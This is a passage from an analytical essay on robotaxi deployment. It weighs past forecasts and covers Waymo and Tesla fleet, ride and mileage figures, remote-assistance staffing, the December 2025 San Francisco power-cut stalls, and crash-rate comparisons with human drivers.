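That defence is weak. Brooks's 2018 prediction didn't mention remote helpers. As he recalls it, the meaning of "self-driving" at the time ruled out only remote drivers, and Waymo's staff don't drive the cars remotely. If Brooks adds a condition after the fact, executives could fairly ask to drop one from their own predictions.

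Brooks's better defence is that his prediction specified "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points. After two dozen rides in San Francisco in 2025, he complained that Waymo chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him right at his house. If "arbitrary" means anywhere the passenger chooses, the prediction still stands, but only because passengers may have to walk a short distance to or from the car.

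Brooks doesn't always treat "no earlier than" as just a lower limit that leaves open when the event will happen. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and now that they are nowhere near that share, he says he was far too optimistic. A lower limit isn't too optimistic just because the event comes later, so he must mean his dates partly as estimates. As an estimate, 2032 was much too pessimistic.

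Brooks also underestimated Tesla. In March 2025 he predicted that only Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, would determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the US over the next decade. In January 2026 he added that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, and that its taxis without steering wheels were years from realistic deployment. Ehsan reports that these taxis, called Cybercabs, began rolling out in Austin that September.

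By late October, Tesla's taxis had driven more miles in Austin in one week than Waymo's, and Musk declared victory. But Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). So Brooks was right about who was ahead and, so far, wrong to dismiss Tesla. His claim about which companies will decide the outcome covers the period to 2036.

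Yarrow Bouchard, once very optimistic about Tesla's approach, was more pessimistic than Brooks. In late 2025 Bouchard argued that Tesla had tried and failed to reach general autonomy through sheer scale, so scale was unlikely to work for Waymo either. Bouchard thought Waymo might lose money indefinitely or shut down as Cruise had.

The next year's events counted against this view. Waymo expanded from five metropolitan areas to about fifteen, and Tesla removed the safety monitors from its cars in Texas and Florida. Bouchard had suspected that Waymo needed a lot of custom engineering for each new area, perhaps too much for the service to spread widely. Adding about ten areas in a year makes that harder to believe, at least for large American cities with mild weather.

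But most of the predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. "May be doomed" has no date or probability, and Waymo could grow quickly while losing money. Bouchard did make one dated forecast in a January 2026 discussion, doubting that Tesla would reach Level 4 or 5 at a human standard of safety within two years. Tesla's removal of the monitors doesn't settle that forecast, because it doesn't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

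### Were the experts too optimistic?

People often say that everyone in the field expected driverless cars to arrive soon. Brooks writes that self-driving turned out to be much harder than everyone believed, and recalls that readers found his 2018 predictions very pessimistic for the time.

Christiano, by contrast, remembers skepticism. When he asked people in technology companies, universities and the self-driving industry about his 2016 forecast, almost all of them thought even a 50% chance was too high. The three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk.

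Christiano's evidence is thin, because three insiders are a very small sample and he was looking for people to bet against, which would bring him doubters. Karpathy was also an insider, and after his ride in Palo Alto he thought the product was very close. Still, Christiano's account refutes the claim that *everyone* was too optimistic, since people bet money against him and won.

The two accounts may also concern different events. Someone could expect a company to sell a driverless car by 2021 and still doubt that taxi services would spread to ten cities by 2023, because that expansion requires permits, depots and thousands of vehicles as well as software.

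Valuations are poor evidence of what investors thought likely. Investors once valued Cruise at $30 billion. If they thought success would make it worth $300 billion, a 10% chance of success was enough to justify that price. Many of them could have bought shares while expecting Cruise to fail.

An executive's forecast mostly shows what a company wants customers, investors and its own engineers to expect. Executives have reasons to announce an early date, and one who privately expects to wait until 2040 has little reason to tell a reporter. The people who collect these forecasts also choose which ones to include. Brooks shows his chart to remind people how strong the hype was, and people who list Musk's promises are more likely to remember the promised million robotaxis than a factory that opened on schedule.

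Editors chose headlines they thought readers would click on. Headlines tend to leave out conditions, such as regulatory approval, and rarely give probabilities. An attempt to reconstruct expert opinion in 2017 from old headlines will therefore overrepresent the boldest experts and their strongest claims.

Bets are more informative because a careless answer costs money, but a bet at even odds shows only that one person thought the chance was above 50% and the other thought it was below. We know Christiano's figure was 60% because he wrote it down, while the people who bet against him could have believed anything from 1% to 49%. People who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him, and people who lose bets don't usually publish an explanation of what they got wrong.

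## Deployment counts: cars, rides and miles

Waymo can start service in a city with a few dozen cars, so a list of cities doesn't show how much driving its driverless taxis do. Counts of cars, rides and miles are better measures. All three grew very fast until late 2025 and more slowly in 2026, and Waymo still does only a tiny share of the country's driving.

### How many cars

Press accounts usually put Waymo's fleet at about 600 cars in 2020 and 2,000 in August 2025. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports about 4,000 by October 2026, so on these figures the fleet doubled in 14 months.

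Waymo doesn't regularly publish the number of cars in its fleet, but its safety recalls provide a rough count. When it finds a fault in its driving software, it reports how many vehicles are affected to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Most of its taxis run much the same software, so the number is usually close to the size of the whole driverless fleet.

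| Date of the recall, or of the faulty software | Cars |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 |
| Later in 2024 | 672 |
| Until early November 2024 | 1,212 |
| August to early November 2025 | 3,067 |
| April 2026 | 3,791 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 |

The figure of 444 comes from Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025), 672 from The Robot Report, and 4,488 from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The other figures come from Waymo's filings, such as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025).

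By this count, the fleet grew two and a half times in the year to November 2025, but by less than half in the following year. The press figures show faster recent growth, probably because they measure something else. The 3,067 recalled cars were capable of driverless operation, according to NHTSA. Some may not have started carrying passengers.

DiMauro's sources said Waymo planned to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, paid for partly with a $5 billion loan. Stumpf noted in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the same plan called for 8,000 by the end of 2026. The 2026 target now looks out of reach. Waymo added about 700 driverless cars between April and November, or 100 a month, and was still about 3,500 short at the end of November. It might get closer by counting cars it has bought but not yet put into service. To reach 20,000 on time, it would have to add about 1,200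 cars a month, twelve times its recent pace.

### Rides and cities

Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Weekly rides doubled about every five months, and eWeek suggested that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 Waymo was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week, according to Hong (2026), *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. By October it was averaging more than half a million, Stumpf reports, so the doubling from 250,000 took between 10 and 18 months.

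Between February and October, Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities, but its weekly rides rose by only about a quarter. Its operations in most of the new cities are small. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces September fleet sizes of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. California had 357,000 rides a week that month, about 70% of Waymo's national total.

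It's also risky to estimate rides from the number of cars. Herger put Waymo's rides in the San Francisco area at 1.4 million a month and, since the area had just under a third of the fleet, guessed that Waymo gave about 4 million nationally. But the state regulator's figures imply fewer than 1.3 million a month for all of California in July and August. The national figure of half a million rides a week is about 2.2 million a month, little more than half of Herger's guess. Waymo's cars in California were giving about 24 rides a day each in September, and its cars elsewhere perhaps half as many.

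These figures are all American. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in China. Baidu said in November 2025 that it had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, about as many as Waymo was providing that spring.

### Miles with nobody in the car

California requires robotaxi companies to report miles as well as rides, which makes its figures the most useful public record. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 18% more than in the second quarter, according to Hubbard. It gave 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer than in the second quarter. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier.

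Passengers travelled slightly farther in total, about 17.3 million miles compared with 16.6 million in the previous quarter, because the average ride lengthened from 3.93 miles to 4.25. Waymo's cars drove about five million more miles than in the previous quarter, but only about 0.7 million of those additional miles were with passengers aboard.

The miles Waymo's cars drove with no ride assigned rose by 50% in the quarter. These exclude the empty miles that any taxi drives on the way to its next passenger. Hubbard suggests three possible reasons for the rise, though the figures don't show which is right: Waymo added cars faster than it found customers, it was preparing to serve new areas, or it was still spreading its cars inefficiently after the freeway suspension.

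The quarterly total also doesn't show that rides recovered sharply in September. Waymo averaged about 315,000 rides a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September, after it began returning to freeways. September's rides were 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

Empty miles should count when measuring safety, because an empty car can still hit a pedestrian. They also create work for remote staff, who help the cars about as often per mile as before. But the 33.3 million figure overstates how much transport Waymo provides by nearly a factor of two.

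Maps can overstate deployment even more. The area that Waymo listed in its California filing grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. Those 18 counties are the ones where the state had given it permission to operate in August. The published filing leaves out the number of trips in each tract, so we can't tell how many of the tracts Waymo has ever served.

### Tesla's ten million miles

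On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't explain whether the total included miles driven with a safety monitor or during testing before paid rides began.

Tesla's total of 10 million miles probably includes a good many supervised miles. By Tesla's count, its taxis had driven just over one million miles without a monitor by 3 September. To drive all 10 million without one, the taxis would have had to average about 700,000 unmonitored miles a week over the next three months. That's possible, but in late October Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, which suggests that Tesla's whole fleet had only just reached that pace.

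Kothari also compares Tesla's quick start with Waymo's first 10 million miles, which took ten years. Most of those were test miles, driven with a person at the wheel and much older technology, so the comparison shows little about whose software is better today.

Tesla published a clearer figure in its first robotaxi safety report, which gave 608,130 miles driven without a monitor in Dallas between 22 January and 18 October, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). We can compare this figure with another company's record because we know the place, the dates and that no monitor was in the car.

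Vehicle registrations are a weak measure too. On 17 November, Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs in Texas in one afternoon, bringing its total there to 1,507 driverless vehicles, 773 of them Cybercabs. This moved Tesla ahead of Waymo, which had 1,321, without adding any rides. At the time, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin.

IT之家 cautions that a registered car may not have begun carrying passengers, and other counts suggest that many haven't. A crowd-sourced tracker cited by Kothari put Tesla's fleet at about 1,300 across all states in December, fewer than Tesla had registered in Texas alone. Waymo's registrations also overstate its working fleet, since it had only about 500 cars in service in its four Texas cities in September.

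### Small shares and fast growth

Waymo had driven 96 million miles with no human driver by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 271.3 million a year later. It drove about 175 million miles in that year, nearly twice as many as in all the years before. Waymo's total covers only its five largest established areas, so it leaves out miles driven elsewhere. By late October the company had passed 300 million, according to Fraga (2026), *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

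Now compare those 175 million miles with all driving in the United States. Kalra and Paddock's figure for 2013 was nearly three trillion miles a year:

175 million ÷ 3 trillion ≈ 0.006%

That is about one mile in 17,000. Americans drive somewhat more now than in 2013, so the true share is a little lower.

Waymo's share of miles driven is much higher in California. The state has between a ninth and an eighth of the country's people. If they drive about as much as other Americans, they cover roughly 86 billion miles a quarter, and Waymo's 33.3 million would be 0.04% of that, or one mile in 2,600. Counting only the streets where Waymo operates would raise the share again, perhaps a great deal. For a question about competition with human taxi drivers, the best denominator would be taxi rides in the cities where Waymo operates.

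Waymo's growth rate and its share of American travel both describe the company accurately, and people cite whichever supports their point. The growth rate is useful to an investor who wants to know whether the business is growing, while the share shows that driverless cars clearly haven't changed how Americans travel.

A service that does only 0.006% of the country's driving would reach 10% in about 11 years if its mileage doubled every year, or in about 16 years if it doubled every 18 months. Waymo's growth has slowed recently, which is a good reason to be cautious about both projections. Even 20,000 cars, each driven as far as Waymo's are now, would cover only about 1.1 billion miles a year, or one in every 2,800 miles driven in the US.

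### Does a small fleet show that driving is unsolved?

Sceptics argue that the small number of driverless cars shows the software must still be missing something important. Taxi companies spend a lot on drivers, so a company whose software drove as well as a person should put it in every car it could get. Waymo began testing cars with nobody at the wheel in 2017, and nine years later it has fewer than 5,000.

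In 2018, Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) that the Chrysler deal excited him because he believed driverless cars were about to become a large business. The deals didn't require Waymo to buy all of these vehicles, and it used few of them. In November 2026, its driverless fleet was about 5% of the 82,000 vehicles in the two deals, and some of that fleet came from other manufacturers. A third of the cars Waymo has registered in Texas are Ojai vans, made by the Chinese company Zeekr.

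A shortage of vehicles is unlikely to explain Waymo's slow start. The company had deals for far more cars than it needed, and for years afterwards it ran only a few hundred. I think the sceptics are mostly right that the software wasn't ready during that period.

It's harder to explain why the fleet is still small. Each explanation leads us to expect something different:

| Why the fleet is small | What we would expect | What happened in 2026 |
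|---|---|---|
| The cars cost too much to run | Losses rise as the fleet grows | The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier |
| Governments withhold permits | Waymo grows fastest where rules are loosest | Waymo gave about 70% of its rides in California, which has stricter rules than Texas or Florida |
| Waymo is cautious | It holds cars back even when they cause little harm | It took its cars off freeways after incidents that caused no collisions |
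| Too few people want rides | Extra cars mostly drive around empty | This happened in California in the summer, but rides rose 24% in September |
| Factories can't supply enough cars | The existing cars stay busy | The share of empty miles rose |

The evidence is clearest on permits. Permits matter in places such as London, where Waymo didn't have one in September, but they can't explain why Waymo had only about 500 cars in service in Texas.

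The evidence on cost is harder to interpret, because the division's accounts include businesses other than Waymo. Hong reports that the division's revenue rose only 8% in a year, while Waymo's California rides rose by about half. Waymo may have cut its fares, or another business in the division may have shrunk. Waymo has money to buy cars, since it raised $16 billion from investors in February and also has the October loan. But a company that loses money on each ride has a good reason to grow slowly, even if its software is excellent.

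Caution partly overlaps with the sceptics' explanation. Waymo recalled its fleet in November after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it had no final fix by the end of the month (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Caution explains part of the delay, since a less careful company might have left its cars on the freeway, but Waymo was being cautious about something its software couldn't yet do reliably. Caution would be a separate explanation only if Waymo were holding back cars that already drove well enough.

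Waymo could test whether demand is the limit by lowering its fares. If rides rose quickly and filled the empty cars, the earlier fares were the obstacle. If passengers still stayed away because the cars avoided freeways or took slow routes, the software would again be part of the problem. Supply is probably not the current limit, because a company with too few cars doesn't usually let them drive more miles with no ride assigned. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, says that Waymo needs more vehicles for its worldwide expansion, which may be true of its plans for 2027.

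Waymo's growth since 2024 has weakened the argument from small fleet size. When it had 444 cars, one could reasonably suspect that the service was an expensive demonstration that couldn't expand. Waymo now has ten times as many cars and gives more than half a million rides a week, so its software is good enough for a large public service in chosen cities. A sceptic can still argue that it isn't good enough for everywhere else, but fleet size is poor evidence for that, since Waymo could add many more cars in the cities it already serves.

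Hyundai now says it will build "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo, which sounds like the announcements of 2018. The number of those cars that carry passengers will be more informative. If Waymo has 20,000 busy taxis at the end of 2027, its small fleet in 2026 will look like an early stage of growth. If it has that many cars but they drive half their miles empty, we should suspect a problem with price or demand. If it still has about 5,000, despite having the money and a willing manufacturer, the sceptics' explanation will look much stronger than it does now.

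## Human help behind driverless cars

The miles Waymo counts are driven with nobody at the wheel, but people still help with some of them. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California stopped and needed help from the remote team about 1,760 times a day in the third quarter of 2026. Whether we should call such a car driverless depends mostly on what the helpers do and what the car does when nobody answers.

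### What happens when a car is unsure

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, said that its staff can offer advice but the software decides whether and how to act on it. Most of the companies gave similar answers. Waymo's reply describes the process in the most detail.

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
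2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant who has a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The assistant looks at images from the car's cameras, then answers the question or suggests a path.
4. Meanwhile the car keeps making its own decisions, and it usually settles the question before an answer arrives.
5. If an answer does arrive, the car checks it against current conditions. It then carries out the manoeuvre itself or rejects the advice.
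6. The assistant takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

The exchange between the car and the human assistant takes seconds on average. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, then rejoined the road at the assistant's suggestion. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend.

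Waymo's assistants start watching a car only when it sends a request for help, whereas a safety monitor has to notice trouble without being alerted. Waymo says its staff have never driven a car remotely on the road.

Tesla's staff can go further by changing a car's path or nudging it a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that nobody has to go out and move it. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets an assistant prompt a car stuck in a lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

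| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | Several US centres |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas |
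| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US centres |

The seventh company, Motional, also uses remote staff but typically keeps a person in the vehicle, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

The report criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, partly because signals take longer to reach them. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for the Philippines and 150 milliseconds for the US centres. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when someone is telling a stopped car that the road ahead is closed, though it could matter a lot if they were steering a moving car. The more serious criticism is that assistants in the Philippines advise cars on American roads but need only a Philippine driving licence, not an American one.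 Waymo says it trains them in the local US rules.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The car can use its sensors to reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, but it is less able to check an assistant's answer to a question its software couldn't resolve.

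### How often they help

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff step in. California's figures provide some of this information for Waymo, which had 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter, or one every 205 miles.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines these stops as cases where a car has halted and can't proceed without outside help. The car must be stopped for at least 30 seconds to count in fleet totals and two minutes to be reported individually. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had wanted to report only the cars that staff had to go and fetch, while San Francisco saw value in counting every call for help.

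Hubbard doesn't say which threshold the count of 161,824 uses. Under either threshold, the count leaves out requests made while a car is moving and those answered within a few seconds, so Waymo's staff help more often than the figure suggests. The count may also include some stops in which the car would have managed alone. Waymo argues that someone would have to review each stop to be sure the help was necessary.

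The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the public figures show no recent progress. Waymo told Markey in February that better software had materially reduced requests per mile over time, and that it expected the improvement to continue. One flat quarter doesn't refute this, especially since Waymo counts requests and California counts stops.

Earlier figures for the industry seem far worse. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, and Cruise confirmed to CNBC that its cars used help every four or five miles. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that cars were still believed to get help every few miles.

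The Cruise and California figures cover different events, so they don't show that Waymo is 40 times better than Cruise was. Cruise's figure covered every session that a car opened, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars resolved many of these before a person looked. California's figure covers only cars that stood still. A fair comparison would need Waymo's count of requests, which the company treats as a trade secret.

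### How many assistants per 100 cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, when the company had 3,000 cars. About half of its assistants work in the US, including everyone on a senior team that deals with collisions and the police.

Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars is 2.3 assistants per 100 cars, but many of those cars were parked or charging. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. About 1,600 cars were driving at a typical moment if a car on the road averaged 15 mph, including time at traffic lights, or about 1,200 if it averaged 20 mph.

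| What we compare | Assistants per 100 cars |
|---|---|
| Assistants on duty and all 3,000 cars | 2.3 |
| Assistants on duty and cars on the road, at 15 mph | 4.4 |
| Assistants on duty and cars on the road, at 20 mph | 5.9 |
| Assistants employed and all 3,000 cars, if each works 40 hours a week | 9.8 |

The last row is higher because staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes about four people. None of the rows includes cleaners, mechanics or the staff who talk to passengers.

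Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, or five to seven per 100. If Cruise meant cars on the road, Waymo's ratio of assistants to cars is only a little lower. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to a commentary on Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule.

We can also use these numbers to check Brooks's remark. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 42 million seconds a week, or roughly ten seconds for each mile the fleet drives. If a request takes 20 seconds and the assistants are busy half the time, they could answer one request for every four miles the fleet drives. We don't know that they do, but a request every few miles and a stop every 205 miles could both be true.

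### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires of any driver, but they sometimes sent a human assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross.

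At first this worked. Waymo detected the first dark signals around noon, and for several hours its cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble, according to a January filing by Waymo (2026). At about 3 pm it began calling some cars back because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm and resumed it in most of the city the next day.

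By then Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly as many stops as Waymo reported across California on an average day the following summer. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

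Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and said its 911 dispatchers had faced long waits. State law requires companies to connect emergency workers to a remote assistant within 30 seconds. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, has complained that the state lets companies certify their own compliance and doesn't collect their response times.

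The trouble that day was that so many requests came at once, rather than the total amount of help needed. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, that would have been 58 hours of work, which 70 assistants could finish in under an hour.

Remote assistance is cheap because cars usually get stuck at different times. Suppose five assistants serve 100 cars, and each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. More than five cars will need help at once only about 0.05% of the time, so cars rarely have to wait. If a power cut leaves all 100 cars needing help at once, 95 of them have to wait. Until the day of the power cut, the average rate of help is the same as it would be if no power cut were coming, so no one can judge the risk from it.

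Stuck cars can also make the problem worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who freed one car might achieve nothing until someone moved the car in front. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake. Waymo says that a car that loses its connection can drive on until it finds somewhere to pull over, but this doesn't help much if the connection works and nobody is free to answer.

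In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure". This seems right, since the cars could cross dark junctions and did so thousands of times. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and hadn't adapted them to a larger one. It has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark signals, and can mark an area as having no power so that cars there send fewer requests. In May 2026, at the regulator's request, it submitted further procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, according to CPUC (2026).

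Brooks describes the check as a debugging feature that Waymo is now removing. If he is right, a future fall in the rate of help would not by itself show that the software had improved, because a company can also lower the rate by programming its cars to request help less often. That would leave nobody to catch the errors the checks were meant to prevent.

### Doors, tow trucks and other errands

Some problems require someone to go to the car. If a passenger leaves a door open, a Waymo can't close it and drive away. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close doors and do similar small jobs. The workers find these jobs through an app called Honk, which tow-truck operators also use to find cars with more serious faults. Other people clean the cars and plug them in.

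A taxi driver does most of these errands without anyone noticing. The need for gig workers to do them is evidence against the claim that the service runs without human help, but not about how well the software drives, since closing a door takes no driving skill. A big earthquake could stop the gig workers from reaching the cars just when many cars need them.

### Is the car still driverless?

Karpathy told Patel that companies hadn't really removed the person from the car but had moved them "to somewhere where you can't see them". Sceptics often cite this as evidence that driverless cars are partly an illusion. Defenders reply that giving a car occasional advice isn't the same as driving it. The newsletter Changing Lanes adds that companies never hid the practice, so Waymo's admission that some assistants work in the Philippines was less scandalous than it sounded.

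The staffing figures support the defenders. If Waymo had simply moved its drivers to an office, it would have needed between 1,200 and 1,600 of them on duty in February. It had 70 people on duty, about 95% fewer, and they weren't driving the cars.

But the sceptics are right that the service depends on these people. Learner drivers have to deal with dark traffic lights, yet the cars' requests for help with them blocked junctions and closed the service for the night. Stopping to wait isn't always safe either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use and stopped in a lane with no shoulder. Four vehicles went around it before another driver crashed trying to do the same.

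It's therefore reasonable to say that Waymo's cars drive themselves and that its taxi service still needs people. Tesla's case is less clear because its staff can drive a car remotely, though only slowly and as a last resort, and the company hasn't disclosed how often they do.

### What to ask about other "autonomous" products

Suppose a company sells an AI that answers customers' phone calls and says that 96% of calls never reach a person. A buyer should ask what "reach" means, because staff might be approving refunds in the background without joining the call. The buyer should also ask who notices when something goes wrong. If the AI reliably signals when it needs help, a few people on standby may be enough, but if it makes mistakes without signalling, somebody has to check every call.

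The number of calls one person covers also matters, as does what happens when a billing error makes thousands of customers call on the same morning with the same unfamiliar problem. If the company reports a year later that the figure has risen to 99%, the buyer should find out whether the AI got better at handling calls or just stopped asking for help with the difficult ones.

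## Crash and incident records

Mile for mile, Waymo's robotaxis are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Waymo's researchers, an insurers' institute and a reinsurance company have all found this, though their estimates of the difference vary. Tesla has published much less, and early figures for Cruise looked worse than those for human drivers. Crash rates leave out failures that hurt nobody, such as driving past a school bus while children are getting off.

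### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars. Waymo counts its crashes from these reports, sorts them by severity, and divides each count by the miles its cars have driven with no human driver. For the crash rate of human drivers, it uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the same areas, leaving out freeways.

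Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo gives the most weight to human crashes in the places where its own cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, and the second rate is the one to compare with a robotaxi's. In 2022, police across the US recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing robotaxis with the first figure makes them look almost twice as bad.

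Police reports also miss some crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction explains only a small part of the result. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo's researchers published a version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found significantly lower rates of injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments than among human drivers. Waymo's cars did best at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off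 an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

Waymo's September 2026 release covers nearly five times as many miles:

| Outcome, to the end of June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
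| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In the last row, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Because Waymo's count is so small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 85% to 99%.

### What outsiders found

The best independent study comes from IIHS, which insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Those included 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

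The 68% depends on a judgement about which crashes to count. The paper's figures imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, but it counts only 159 as reportable. If it had counted 180, and the same ratio held for Waymo, the reduction would have been about 64%.

The researchers don't work for Waymo, but they had to rely on its data. Waymo supplied the mileage, and companies write the descriptions of their own crashes. Relying on company data can greatly affect the results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read such descriptions from every company that files them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions.

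Even when Jang used the points of contact, driverless cars in the more severe rear-end crashes hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them. Teoh and colleagues found that drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, which is some evidence that abrupt braking by driverless cars doesn't explain the imbalance. However, there were too few crashes to rule out chance.

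Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. These figures are not fully independent, because Waymo took part in the comparison.

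### Does Waymo drive on easier roads?

Critics doubt the comparison between Waymo's crash record and that of human drivers because Waymo chooses where its cars go. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city roads the company has already mapped. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

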